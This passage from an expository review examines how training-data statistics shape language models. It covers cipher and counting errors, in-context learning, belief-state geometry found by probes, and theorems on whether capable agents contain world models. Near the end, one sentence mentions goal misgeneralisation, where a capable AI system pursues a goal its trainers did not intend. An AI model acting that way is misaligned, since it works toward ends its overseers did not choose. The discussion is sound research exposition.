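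McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To vary how probable the answers were, they took 100 sentences from a news site and replaced some words with improbable ones that still fitted the grammar. They then shuffled the words of these sentences to make an even less probable set. Each replacement had as many letters and tokens as the original word, so length cannot explain the differences in performance.

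| Task | Easier and harder version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probable or improbable answer | 51% and 13% |
| Putting a reversed sentence back in order | Probable or improbable answer | 97% and 53% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order | 80% and 32% |
| Making a word from letters of other words | First letters or second letters | 76% and 3% |
| Calculating a linear function | (9/5)*x* + 32 or (7/5)*x* + 31 | 33% and 0% |
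| Encoding in rot-13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% and 11% |
| Giving a public figure's birthday | Often or rarely mentioned online | 99% and 23% |

The easier linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so its results often appear in text. Counting showed a similar pattern. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97 percent of the time when there were 30 letters, but only 17 percent of the time when there were 29, a less common number.

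GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages in which each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet and 76 percent of those with a shift of three, but only 2 percent of those with a shift of two. A person who can decode shifts of one and three can also decode a shift of two. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were one, three and 13, and these were the only ones on which GPT-4 scored above 3 percent.

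To test whether reverse alphabetical order was harder for the models because it is rarer or because it runs backwards, McCoy and colleagues also had them sort numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 percent of the time in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, so running backwards was not what made reverse alphabetical order harder.

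Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, because shifting a letter 13 places twice returns the original letter. Yet GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences much more accurately than it encoded them. Decoding produces probable text, while encoding produces strings of letters that rarely occur, so this result fits the prediction that the probability of the output affects accuracy more than the probability of the input.

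The theory also predicted which mistakes the models would make. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of an ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely one, then encoded the sentence. When the two models decoded it, both gave the original word more often than the replacement, which was the correct answer.

Some results did not fit the predictions. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from the sample they measured, which is possible but hard to check. The effect of input probability on counting was also inconsistent. In two of the four comparisons, the models did slightly better with the less probable inputs.

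The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer affected accuracy in nearly every comparison. Claude 3 could decode shift ciphers with some rare shifts, but like most of the models, it did unusually well with a shift of 13.

### Models trained to reason

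In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained further by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1. Its accuracy at decoding rot-13 ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between the most and least probable answers was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

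How common the task was seemed to matter much less. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, perhaps because both had become easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words beginning with *i*, o1 again did better on the common version, alphabetical order. It also sometimes wrote more before answering the rare version of a task, even when it was equally accurate on both. For example, it made words from first letters and from second letters almost perfectly, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

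Nobody appears to have repeated the eleven tasks on models released in 2025 or 2026, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), which asked 205 models to count identical symbols in lists of increasing length. Claude Fable 5 was correct at almost every length up to 317, so the contrast between 29 and 30 has disappeared in the best models. But beyond each model's limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, as the formula predicts when a network's count is uncertain.

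Other recent results suggest that models still do better on familiar text. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, failed to decode messages made of random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but kept questioning its answer because it "does not make sense in English". According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solve famous probability puzzles almost perfectly but do significantly worse when the same puzzle comes in an unfamiliar story. For ciphers, models that can run programs can avoid this problem, since a program that shifts letters works equally well on any message.

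### What reinforcement learning adds to the problem

Reinforcement learning adds a second training objective. When researchers use it to improve reasoning, the model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and training makes the kinds of solutions that reach the correct answer more likely. An account of the model's behavior based only on next-token prediction is therefore incomplete.

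Rewarding correct answers does not necessarily remove a model's preference for probable text. If nearly all the coded messages in training decode to ordinary sentences, that preference helps the model earn rewards. In the middle row of the earlier table, a model that writes "changed" whenever the evidence favours "chanted" by 10 to 1 will be right about five times out of six. The preference should weaken if training makes the model better at reading the code or includes many messages with improbable answers.

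In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 competition mathematics problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Just making the original model start with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

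So a model can reason much better while still writing mostly what it learned from next-token prediction, which may be why o1 continued to favor probable answers. But replacing a few tokens can change everything that follows, and in this experiment it nearly doubled the length of the solutions. Replacing tokens also recovered most of the improvement in two other small models, one from a different family, but the largest models may behave differently. Researchers also disagree about whether models gain new abilities from reinforcement learning or mainly learn to use those they already have.

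McCoy and colleagues consider o1's results consistent with their approach because they can attribute the improvement to its reasoning training and the remaining bias to next-token prediction. But with two training goals to choose from, they could have explained a smaller or larger bias equally well. A stricter test would be to predict which gaps reinforcement learning should shrink, then compare the same model before and after it.

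### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model might use the examples only to identify which of its training tasks it faces, or it might work out a task it has never seen.

Suppose a network's training data come from only two biased coins, one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and another that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The network is then given 100 tosses of a new coin, 60 of them heads. If it allows for only the two training coins, it will put almost all its probability on the 80 percent coin and predict heads with a probability of 80 percent. If it instead treats every possible bias as equally likely beforehand, it will predict heads with a probability of about 60 percent. The first approach predicts the training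 coins better, especially after only a few tosses, but fails on new ones.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches in small transformers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The network saw up to 16 examples of inputs *x* with outputs *y* = *w* · *x* + noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training, then tested the networks on new tasks.

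With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the ideal observer that knows only those tasks, and they did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards the best method for any task of this kind. Longer training brought the networks closer to the observer that knows only the training tasks when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and closer to the general method when there were 32,768 or more.

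Training rewarded accuracy only on the training tasks, so the objective and the data alone predict that a network would memorise them. Raventós and colleagues called the general solution "non-Bayesian" because it is not the best solution if the prior contains only those tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained this with Anderson's rational analysis by adding two constraints. Networks prefer simple solutions, and additional training data change them less and less. Let *M* be the predictor that memorises the training tasks and *G* the general one. After *N* training steps on *D* tasks, the network should behave like a weighted average of the two, with weights given by

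log[*P*(*M*)/*P*(*G*)] = *γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup>Δ*L*(*D*) − log 2 × (*K*<sub>*M*</sub><sup>*β*</sup> − *K*<sub>*G*</sub><sup>*β*</sup>).

Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. *K*<sub>*M*</sub> and *K*<sub>*G*</sub> measure how complicated each predictor is. The researchers estimated them by compressing each predictor's code and data as far as they could. *α*, *β* and *γ* are fitted constants.

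Early in training, *N* is small and the penalty for complexity dominates, so the network generalises. Later, memorising's better fit outweighs the penalty, so the network starts to memorise. If *α* is 0.5, *γ*Δ*L* is 0.1 and the complexity term is 10, the switch comes after 10,000 steps. More tasks make memorising more complicated and reduce its advantage, because many memorised tasks cover the possibilities almost as well as the general rule. If the complexity term doubles and the advantage halves, the switch comes after 160,000 steps.

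Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on drawing balls from urns (a version of the coin example with more outcomes), the regression task and a classification task. They fitted the three constants to the networks' predictions under some conditions and used them to predict the rest. The model explained 97 percent of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression. The rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. As the theory predicted, the networks' behaviour changed quickly near the switch, and the time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. The last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

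This theory conflicts with the idea of a fixed threshold. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorising. If memorising has only a tiny advantage, the switch to it could take too long to observe, which would look like a threshold.

The preference for simplicity corrects a prediction that had failed, the kind of repair Gould and Lewontin distrusted. But the repaired theory also made new quantitative predictions, which mostly succeeded. It is less convincing about network size. Wider networks memorised more, and the theory fits this with a smaller *β*, but it did not predict how much smaller. It also needs a list of possible solutions. Two solutions were enough for these tasks, but nobody has such a list for a model trained on the internet.

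The same trade-off might explain GPT-4's trouble with ciphers. If three shifts account for most of the examples online, memorising them may have improved its predictions more efficiently than learning to shift by any number. Neither group tested this.

### Would another theory predict the same errors?

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other training objectives should have similar effects. Any system that models text should favour probable sentences, and any system that learns from statistics should do better with more examples. A network trained to fill in missing words would probably also write "changed" for "chanted". The results are therefore stronger evidence that the statistics of text shape these models than that next-token prediction has an effect of its own.

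Ku and colleagues note that people, like language models, are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would be less sensitive to probability than language models on their tasks, but they did not test people.

A different explanation is that long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) proposes this for tasks that become more tedious without becoming harder, such as counting several words in a long paragraph. A model that counts each item correctly 99 percent of the time will get a list of 29 right 75 percent of the time and a list of 30 right 74 percent of the time. This explains why accuracy falls with length, but not why GPT-4 did so much better at 30 than at 29.

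Text statistics don't explain every error either. When Gemini 3.7 Flash counted past its limit in Dai and Fan's tests, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. A preference for round numbers wouldn't lead a model to count 247 items as 147, so explaining these errors requires knowing how the model counts.

McCoy and colleagues predict a difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks only when a model makes mistakes, so equal accuracy would not refute them. As models improve, comparing accuracy will become less informative unless researchers make the tasks harder or measure effort, as they did with o1. A model would be evidence against the theory if it made many mistakes unrelated to probability, or if it did better on the rarer of two equally complex tasks.

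The most direct test would be to change the training text, as Francl and McDermott did with simulated rooms. Researchers could train two small models on text that differs only in its coded messages, which would mostly use a shift of 13 for one model and a shift of two for the other. If the theory is right, each model should be best at the shift that was most common in its training text. The researchers would also know exactly how often each shift occurred, which is uncertain for GPT-4's training data.

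## Can a network's internal representations be predicted from its training data?

Researchers who generate a network's training text themselves know its statistics exactly, so they can predict how the network's internal activity should be arranged and then test the prediction. The clearest predictions so far concern text from a hidden Markov model, a process whose states an observer cannot see. At each step, the process emits a symbol and either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

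A simple example is a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. Someone who starts reading in the middle does not know which step comes next. If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, the next step must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the reader should give 0 a probability of 50 percent. But if a 0 comes next, the symbol after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

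A reader who remembered only the 50 percent would miss this difference. To keep predicting as well as possible, the reader needs the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far, which researchers call the belief state.

### Two updates for a three-state process

Write the belief state as a row of probabilities *η*, one for each hidden state. When the symbol *x* appears, the new belief state is

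*η*′ = *ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>/(*ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**).

The matrix *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> has a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Each entry is the probability that the process makes that move and emits *x*. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of *x*. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The Mess3 process has three states, three symbols (A, B and C) and two parameters, *α* and *x* (a different *x* from the symbol above). At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* = 0.05 and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability *α* = 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075. Multiplying the transition and emission probabilities gives the matrices for A and B.

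| Current state | A, next state 1 | A, next state 2 | A, next state 3 | B, next state 1 | B, next state 2 | B, next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

Suppose that all three states are equally likely at first, and the symbols A and B appear.

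1. For A, multiply each column of the A matrix by 1/3 and add it up. This gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025, which sum to 0.333. Dividing by the sum gives the belief state (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).
2. For B, the first entry is 0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375, or 0.058. The other two are 0.097 and 0.009, and the sum is 0.163. The new belief state is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

If the second symbol had been another A, the belief state would have been (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). The belief state also depends on the order of the symbols, not just their counts, because B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052).

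### The fractal in the network

A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. In Mess3, each of the three symbols moves the possible beliefs towards a different corner. After every step, the set of possible beliefs consists of three smaller, distorted copies of the previous set. Repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller copies of itself.

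In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out this fractal from the process alone and predicted that a network trained on Mess3 would contain it. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from up to ten symbols and gave it no information about the hidden states. At each position, 64 numbers describe the activity in the network's last layer.

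For every input sequence, the researchers calculated the correct belief state *b*. They then used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and the constants *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *b*, where *a* is the network's activity. A fitted map like this is called a linear probe, and it can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but not bend it. The flattened cloud of network activity closely resembled the predicted fractal.

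A probe with enough freedom might produce a pattern that the network does not contain, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A probe fitted to only 20 percent of the inputs still put the rest in the right places. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was blurred early in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

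### Does the network represent more than the next symbol requires?

A weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief state. For example, the probability that A comes next is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1. A network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities could therefore show the same fractal.

For this reason, Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next symbol. If the network represents beliefs, it should represent these states differently.

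The researchers found that distances between the correct beliefs explained 95 percent of the variance in distances between the network's belief states, while distances between next-symbol probabilities explained 31 percent. This is much stronger evidence than the fractal is that training a network to predict the next symbol can lead it to represent the more distant future.

No single layer contained the whole arrangement, though. The researchers found it only by combining the activity of all the layers, which also gave the probe more inputs. They had expected the last layer to lose some distinctions, since it is used only to compute the next-symbol probabilities.

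The theory also doesn't guarantee a linear representation. Someone else hand-built a transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly, so ordinary training must favour the linear arrangement for some other reason. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses its representation to update beliefs as the formula describes.

Another complication is that many hidden Markov models can generate the same text. For instance, splitting one state into two identical copies doesn't change the text. Shai and colleagues expected networks to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest model. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested this idea on processes that need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but have a small description in mathematics borrowed from quantum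 theory. The networks' activity preserved the geometry of the small description.

### What happens with more or less training

The theory describes the best possible predictor, so how well it fits a network should depend on how close training has brought the network to that ideal. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The networks' predictions and the probe's accuracy both improved smoothly.

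Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for 100 million steps. Its representation kept getting closer to the ideal beliefs for roughly the first 30 million steps, then moved away from them, and the distance seemed to level off.

A transformer of limited size cannot calculate the ideal beliefs exactly, so training may lead it to a slightly different representation. If a network moves along a line from 10 to its destination at 0, and the ideal is at 1, its distance from the ideal shrinks from 9 to 0 and then grows to 1, even though the network never turns back. Farrugia-Roberts thought of this explanation after seeing the distance grow, but used it to predict that the distance would level off before it did. The explanation did not match the measured values closely, and it is based on a single long run.

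Too little training data has a larger effect. Doshi and colleagues used optimal prediction to explain why models represent translated sentences similarly. A network trained on too few of their invented sentences learns only the lower levels of the grammar, so the researchers had to calculate a separate prediction for a reader who doesn't know the upper levels. To predict a real network's representation, one would need to know how much the network had learned.

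### Processes with several parts

Five independent processes with three states each have 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations of states. A belief about all the combinations has 242 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to one. But a separate belief about each process has only two free numbers, or ten for all five. If the processes stay independent given the symbols, these ten numbers contain the same information as the 242.

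Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five processes of this size. They merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the training text showed that a symbol had parts. After training, 11 dimensions were enough to account for 95 percent of the variation in a network's activity. The theory predicted ten dimensions if the network represented a separate belief about each process, and 135 if it represented one joint belief about all five. Larger networks gave similar results, even though they had plenty of room for the joint belief.

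The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which makes separate beliefs less accurate. The five beliefs become linked because a reader cannot tell which symbols are random, and a symbol that is random for one process is random for all of them. Even so, the networks first compressed their activity to about ten dimensions. When more symbols were random, the networks later expanded their activity and predicted better.

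An optimal predictor would have represented the links, so optimal prediction alone does not explain this early stage. The stage resembles how small transformers first learn a general rule for regression and only later memorise their training tasks. These experiments also have the same weakness as Mess3, which is that each belief corresponds to one set of next-symbol probabilities.

### How the architecture changes the representation

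*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks trained on random walks that must end on a fixed square after 20 steps. The networks receive only the moves (left, right, up or down) as input. The best possible prediction of the next move depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps remaining. For example, a walker two squares to the right of its goal with 18 steps remaining should move left with a probability of 31 percent, right with 20 percent, and up or down with 25 percent each. With two steps remaining, it has to move left.

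The transformers represented position and time after their first attention step. Attention weighted all the earlier moves roughly equally, which produces the average move so far. Multiplying this average by the number of steps gives the position. In one version, obstacles gave three different squares exactly the same allowed next moves but different longer-term prospects. The networks still distinguished these squares.

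A probe that recovers the position shows that the network's activity contains this information, but the activity might mostly represent something else. The researchers therefore also tried to reconstruct the activity from three numbers: the average horizontal move, the average vertical move and the logarithm of the time. These accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in activity after the attention step.

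The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted the moves equally well. Probes could recover the same three numbers from these networks' activity, but the numbers accounted for only part of it. The recurrent networks mixed position and time with other information, whereas the transformers isolated those two variables at one stage. The task required both kinds of network to track the same information, but their architecture influenced how they represented it.

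If researchers know the architecture, they can include it in the prediction. Simplex, the research organisation that first looked for the Mess3 fractal in transformers, did this for attention. The formula for updating beliefs processes symbols one after another, while attention adds up separate contributions from all the earlier positions at once. Simplex calculated the best beliefs a network could form under this restriction. For Mess3, the resulting patterns often differed considerably from the usual fractal, and the activity after the first attention step matched them well, though not perfectly.

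### A hidden process in ordinary text

All these predictions require a known process, because researchers need it to calculate the correct beliefs, but nobody knows the process behind ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a hidden process to a language model's writing. While the model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, which were ordered in a ring. At each token, the process kept the same direction with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring directions.

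Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents. A probe of its activity explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. The probe identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer, which used the first model's exact probabilities.

Most of the first network's score of 0.49 did not depend on learning the ring. A second network, trained on documents in which the process could jump from any direction to any other, still scored 0.41 on the original documents, because each direction affects the text differently. The difference between the two scores is better evidence than the 0.49 alone that the first network had learned how the process moves.

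Jerpelea also asked whether the network arranged the eight directions themselves in a ring. The average activity for each direction formed a clear circle, but averaging could produce this even if the network had not learned a ring, because activity just after a switch could still contain traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour.

When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the clear circle disappeared, but a weaker pattern remained. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted the averages best, while in the control networks it fitted no better than most. The ring explained 38 percent of the variation among the averages. Eight unrelated points would give about 29 percent on average, so the effect is small, but the true order would be unlikely to rank first by chance.

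### Does the model use the beliefs that a probe finds?

Researchers can also give a trained language model a sequence generated by a known process. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied, the model's activity moved along a smooth curve.

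They then tried to change the model's predictions by altering this activity. Moving it in a straight line between the activity for a mean of 300 and that for a mean of 700 made the predictions in between too spread out. Moving it along the curve kept them closer to the right shape. The curve therefore matters for the output. However, they made the change in the last layer, which determines the output directly, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model works out the mean.

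Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, also tested earlier layers. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B, a 28-layer language model, long sequences from hidden Markov models. With enough dimensions, a probe could recover the ideal beliefs almost perfectly from nearly the first layer onwards. The researchers then replaced the model's activity at one position with its activity for a different sequence. If the model were using the beliefs there, its prediction should change to suit the other sequence.

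Replacing the activity in later layers had an effect. But when the hidden state changed slowly, replacing the activity in the first three layers had little effect, although the probe already worked well there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe succeeded but the replacements failed completely. So recovering a belief from a model's activity doesn't by itself show that the model uses it.

Dai and colleagues also compared the ideal beliefs with simpler methods the models might be using. The best overall explanation was a weighted combination of the last few symbols, with weights learned from the sequence. This often gives nearly the same answer as full belief updating, since recent symbols usually reveal most about the current state. A probe for beliefs can therefore succeed on a model that never carries out the update formula.

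### Searching for unknown beliefs

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B for belief states without knowing what they might be about. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson then grouped related features and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs about three or four states would. Thirteen groups qualified, compared with three when Levinson grouped features at random.

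A triangle can appear even if the network doesn't represent beliefs, for instance if each feature responds to a different kind of text. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. The position predicted the next token better than the best single feature in five of the 13 groups and in none of the three random groups.

This is weak evidence, because if the five successes had been distributed by chance among all 16 groups, there would still have been a 29 percent chance that none of them was a random group. Also, the position in a triangle consists of two numbers, which can easily predict more than one feature even if they do not describe a belief.

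The most promising group seemed to concern grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. When Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a corner, the text changed as expected 42 percent of the time, more often than for any other group. But one of the random groups reached 36 percent, and the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text. Levinson considers the results preliminary because, without a known hidden variable, there is no correct belief to compare them with.

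### Why language models arrange the months in a circle

Some predictions don't require the whole process. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used only how often pairs of words occur near each other. Researchers can count these pairs, so they don't have to imagine the environment, just as they don't when they use newspaper headlines to measure the demands on memory.

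Language models represent the months of the year in a circle, and Karkada and colleagues explain this as follows:

1. Compare how often two months occur near each other with how often they would if words were independent. In Wikipedia, the result depends mainly on how far apart the months are, so January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August.
2. Make a table of these associations. Simple word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, learn the strongest patterns in such a table.
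3. If the associations depend only on distance around the year, the patterns are waves. For month *m*, the waves that repeat *n* times a year are cos(2π*nm*/12) and sin(2π*nm*/12).
4. If the association falls exponentially with distance, the strength of each wave is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + π<sup>2</sup>*σ*<sup>2</sup>*n*<sup>2</sup>), where *σ* is the distance, in half-years, over which the association falls to about 37 percent. The slowest waves are therefore the strongest. For *σ* = 1, the yearly wave is about 3.7 times as strong as the twice-yearly one.

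The two strongest patterns are a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, which together place the months in order around a circle. Historical years do not repeat, so the same reasoning predicts that they lie along an open curve. For American states, it predicts patterns that vary gradually across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these arrangements in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

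They then removed all the associations between months from the table. The circle remained, with the months in the right order, because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", for example, and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order. So the circle reflects the effect of the seasons on a large part of the vocabulary.

This theory might also explain the ring in Jerpelea's network. Neighbouring directions followed one another in the text, so words typical of one should often have appeared near words typical of the other. In the control documents, any direction was equally likely to follow any other, and no ring formed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the network learned the ring by tracking beliefs or just by learning which words occur together.

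Counts of word pairs cannot explain everything that a language model represents. "May" is both a month and a verb, and a word embedding has only one list of numbers for both meanings. In a language model, the circle formed by the months becomes clearer from layer to layer when the prompt shows that "May" means the month. In RRXOR, pairs of symbols are uncorrelated, so pair counts would predict no structure, yet the network trained on it kept the belief states apart.

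## Does success at a task prove that a system models its world?

In the experiments on hidden processes, networks distinguished between belief states without being directly trained to. Some theorists have tried to prove that such results are unavoidable because any system that performs well enough must contain a world model, an internal representation of how its environment is structured and changes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for several things. Its definition also varies between the proofs.

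### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) gave an early proof of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to control an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter who has to allow for the wind and the angle of a pheasant's flight when shooting at it. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way.

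If a regulator sometimes responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it is not the best possible, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and become simpler. The responses of the simplest of the best regulators are therefore a fixed function of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby called this function a model. They hoped the theorem would be the basis of a "theoretical neurology", since the brain is a regulator too.

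The standard complaint about Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the function from the system's states to the regulator's actions can be constant. If closing a shutter makes a room equally dark in all weather, the simplest successful regulator of the room's brightness always closes the shutter. It counts as a model of the weather even though its behaviour contains no information about it. The outcome doesn't have to be good either, because the theorem measures success by how low the outcome's entropy is. A hunter who never fires always gets the same result, which has zero entropy. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that a successful regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary. So the theorem shows that a good regulator need not act at random, which is much less than its title suggests.

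### What an agent needs in order to reach many goals

A more demanding theorem comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. For them, a world model is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another. They make four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one.
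- The probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. It also accepts goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

If *n* is greater than one, the agent's choices then determine every *P* with an error of at most

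√[2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The proof describes how to extract the probabilities. Suppose a robot presses the button of a faulty lift, and the door opens with an unknown probability.

1. Offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can commit to pressing the button ten times and having the door open at most *r* times, or to pressing it ten times and having the door open more than *r* times. Its actions show which option it chose.
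2. Start with *r* = 0 and increase it. A robot that always takes the likelier option will begin with "more than *r*" and switch to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches the median number of openings.
3. Work back from the switch to the probability. If the robot switches at three, the door opens between about 26 and 36 percent of the time. If it makes 100 attempts and switches at 30, the range narrows to between 29.6 and 30.6 percent.
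4. If the robot is not optimal, it may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

This is like finding out what someone knows about a coin by offering them bets. If they bet well on the number of heads in long series of tosses, their bets reveal the coin's bias, even if they have never thought of it as a number. The theorem is less surprising when put this way, but it applies to any agent that meets the assumptions, however it was built or trained.

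The formula also implies that even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For *P* = 0.5, an optimal agent with goals of 101 steps has a maximum error of 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would has the same maximum error if its goals have 1,001 steps.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent with only immediate goals can succeed without modeling its world. To reach a state in one action, it only has to know which action is most likely to lead there, so even perfect choices need not reveal any of the probabilities. An agent with longer goals may still not model rare events accurately. If an event has probability *P* = 0.01, the maximum error for a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps is 0.014, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

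The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in the model. If two things always change together, the agent can reach its goals without knowing which one causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt implies that the agent needs causal knowledge if it must also adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in the environment.

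Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method starts with the agent's goals and uses its choices to infer the environment. It assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives, which would be false under goal misgeneralisation, where a capable system pursues a goal its trainers did not intend.

Real agents rarely meet a performance bound on every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and proves that even less general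 agents contain enough information for a model.

### Does selection favour accurate perception?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues nearly the opposite. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and accurate perception matters only if it improves behaviour. His interface theory compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use files without resembling them.

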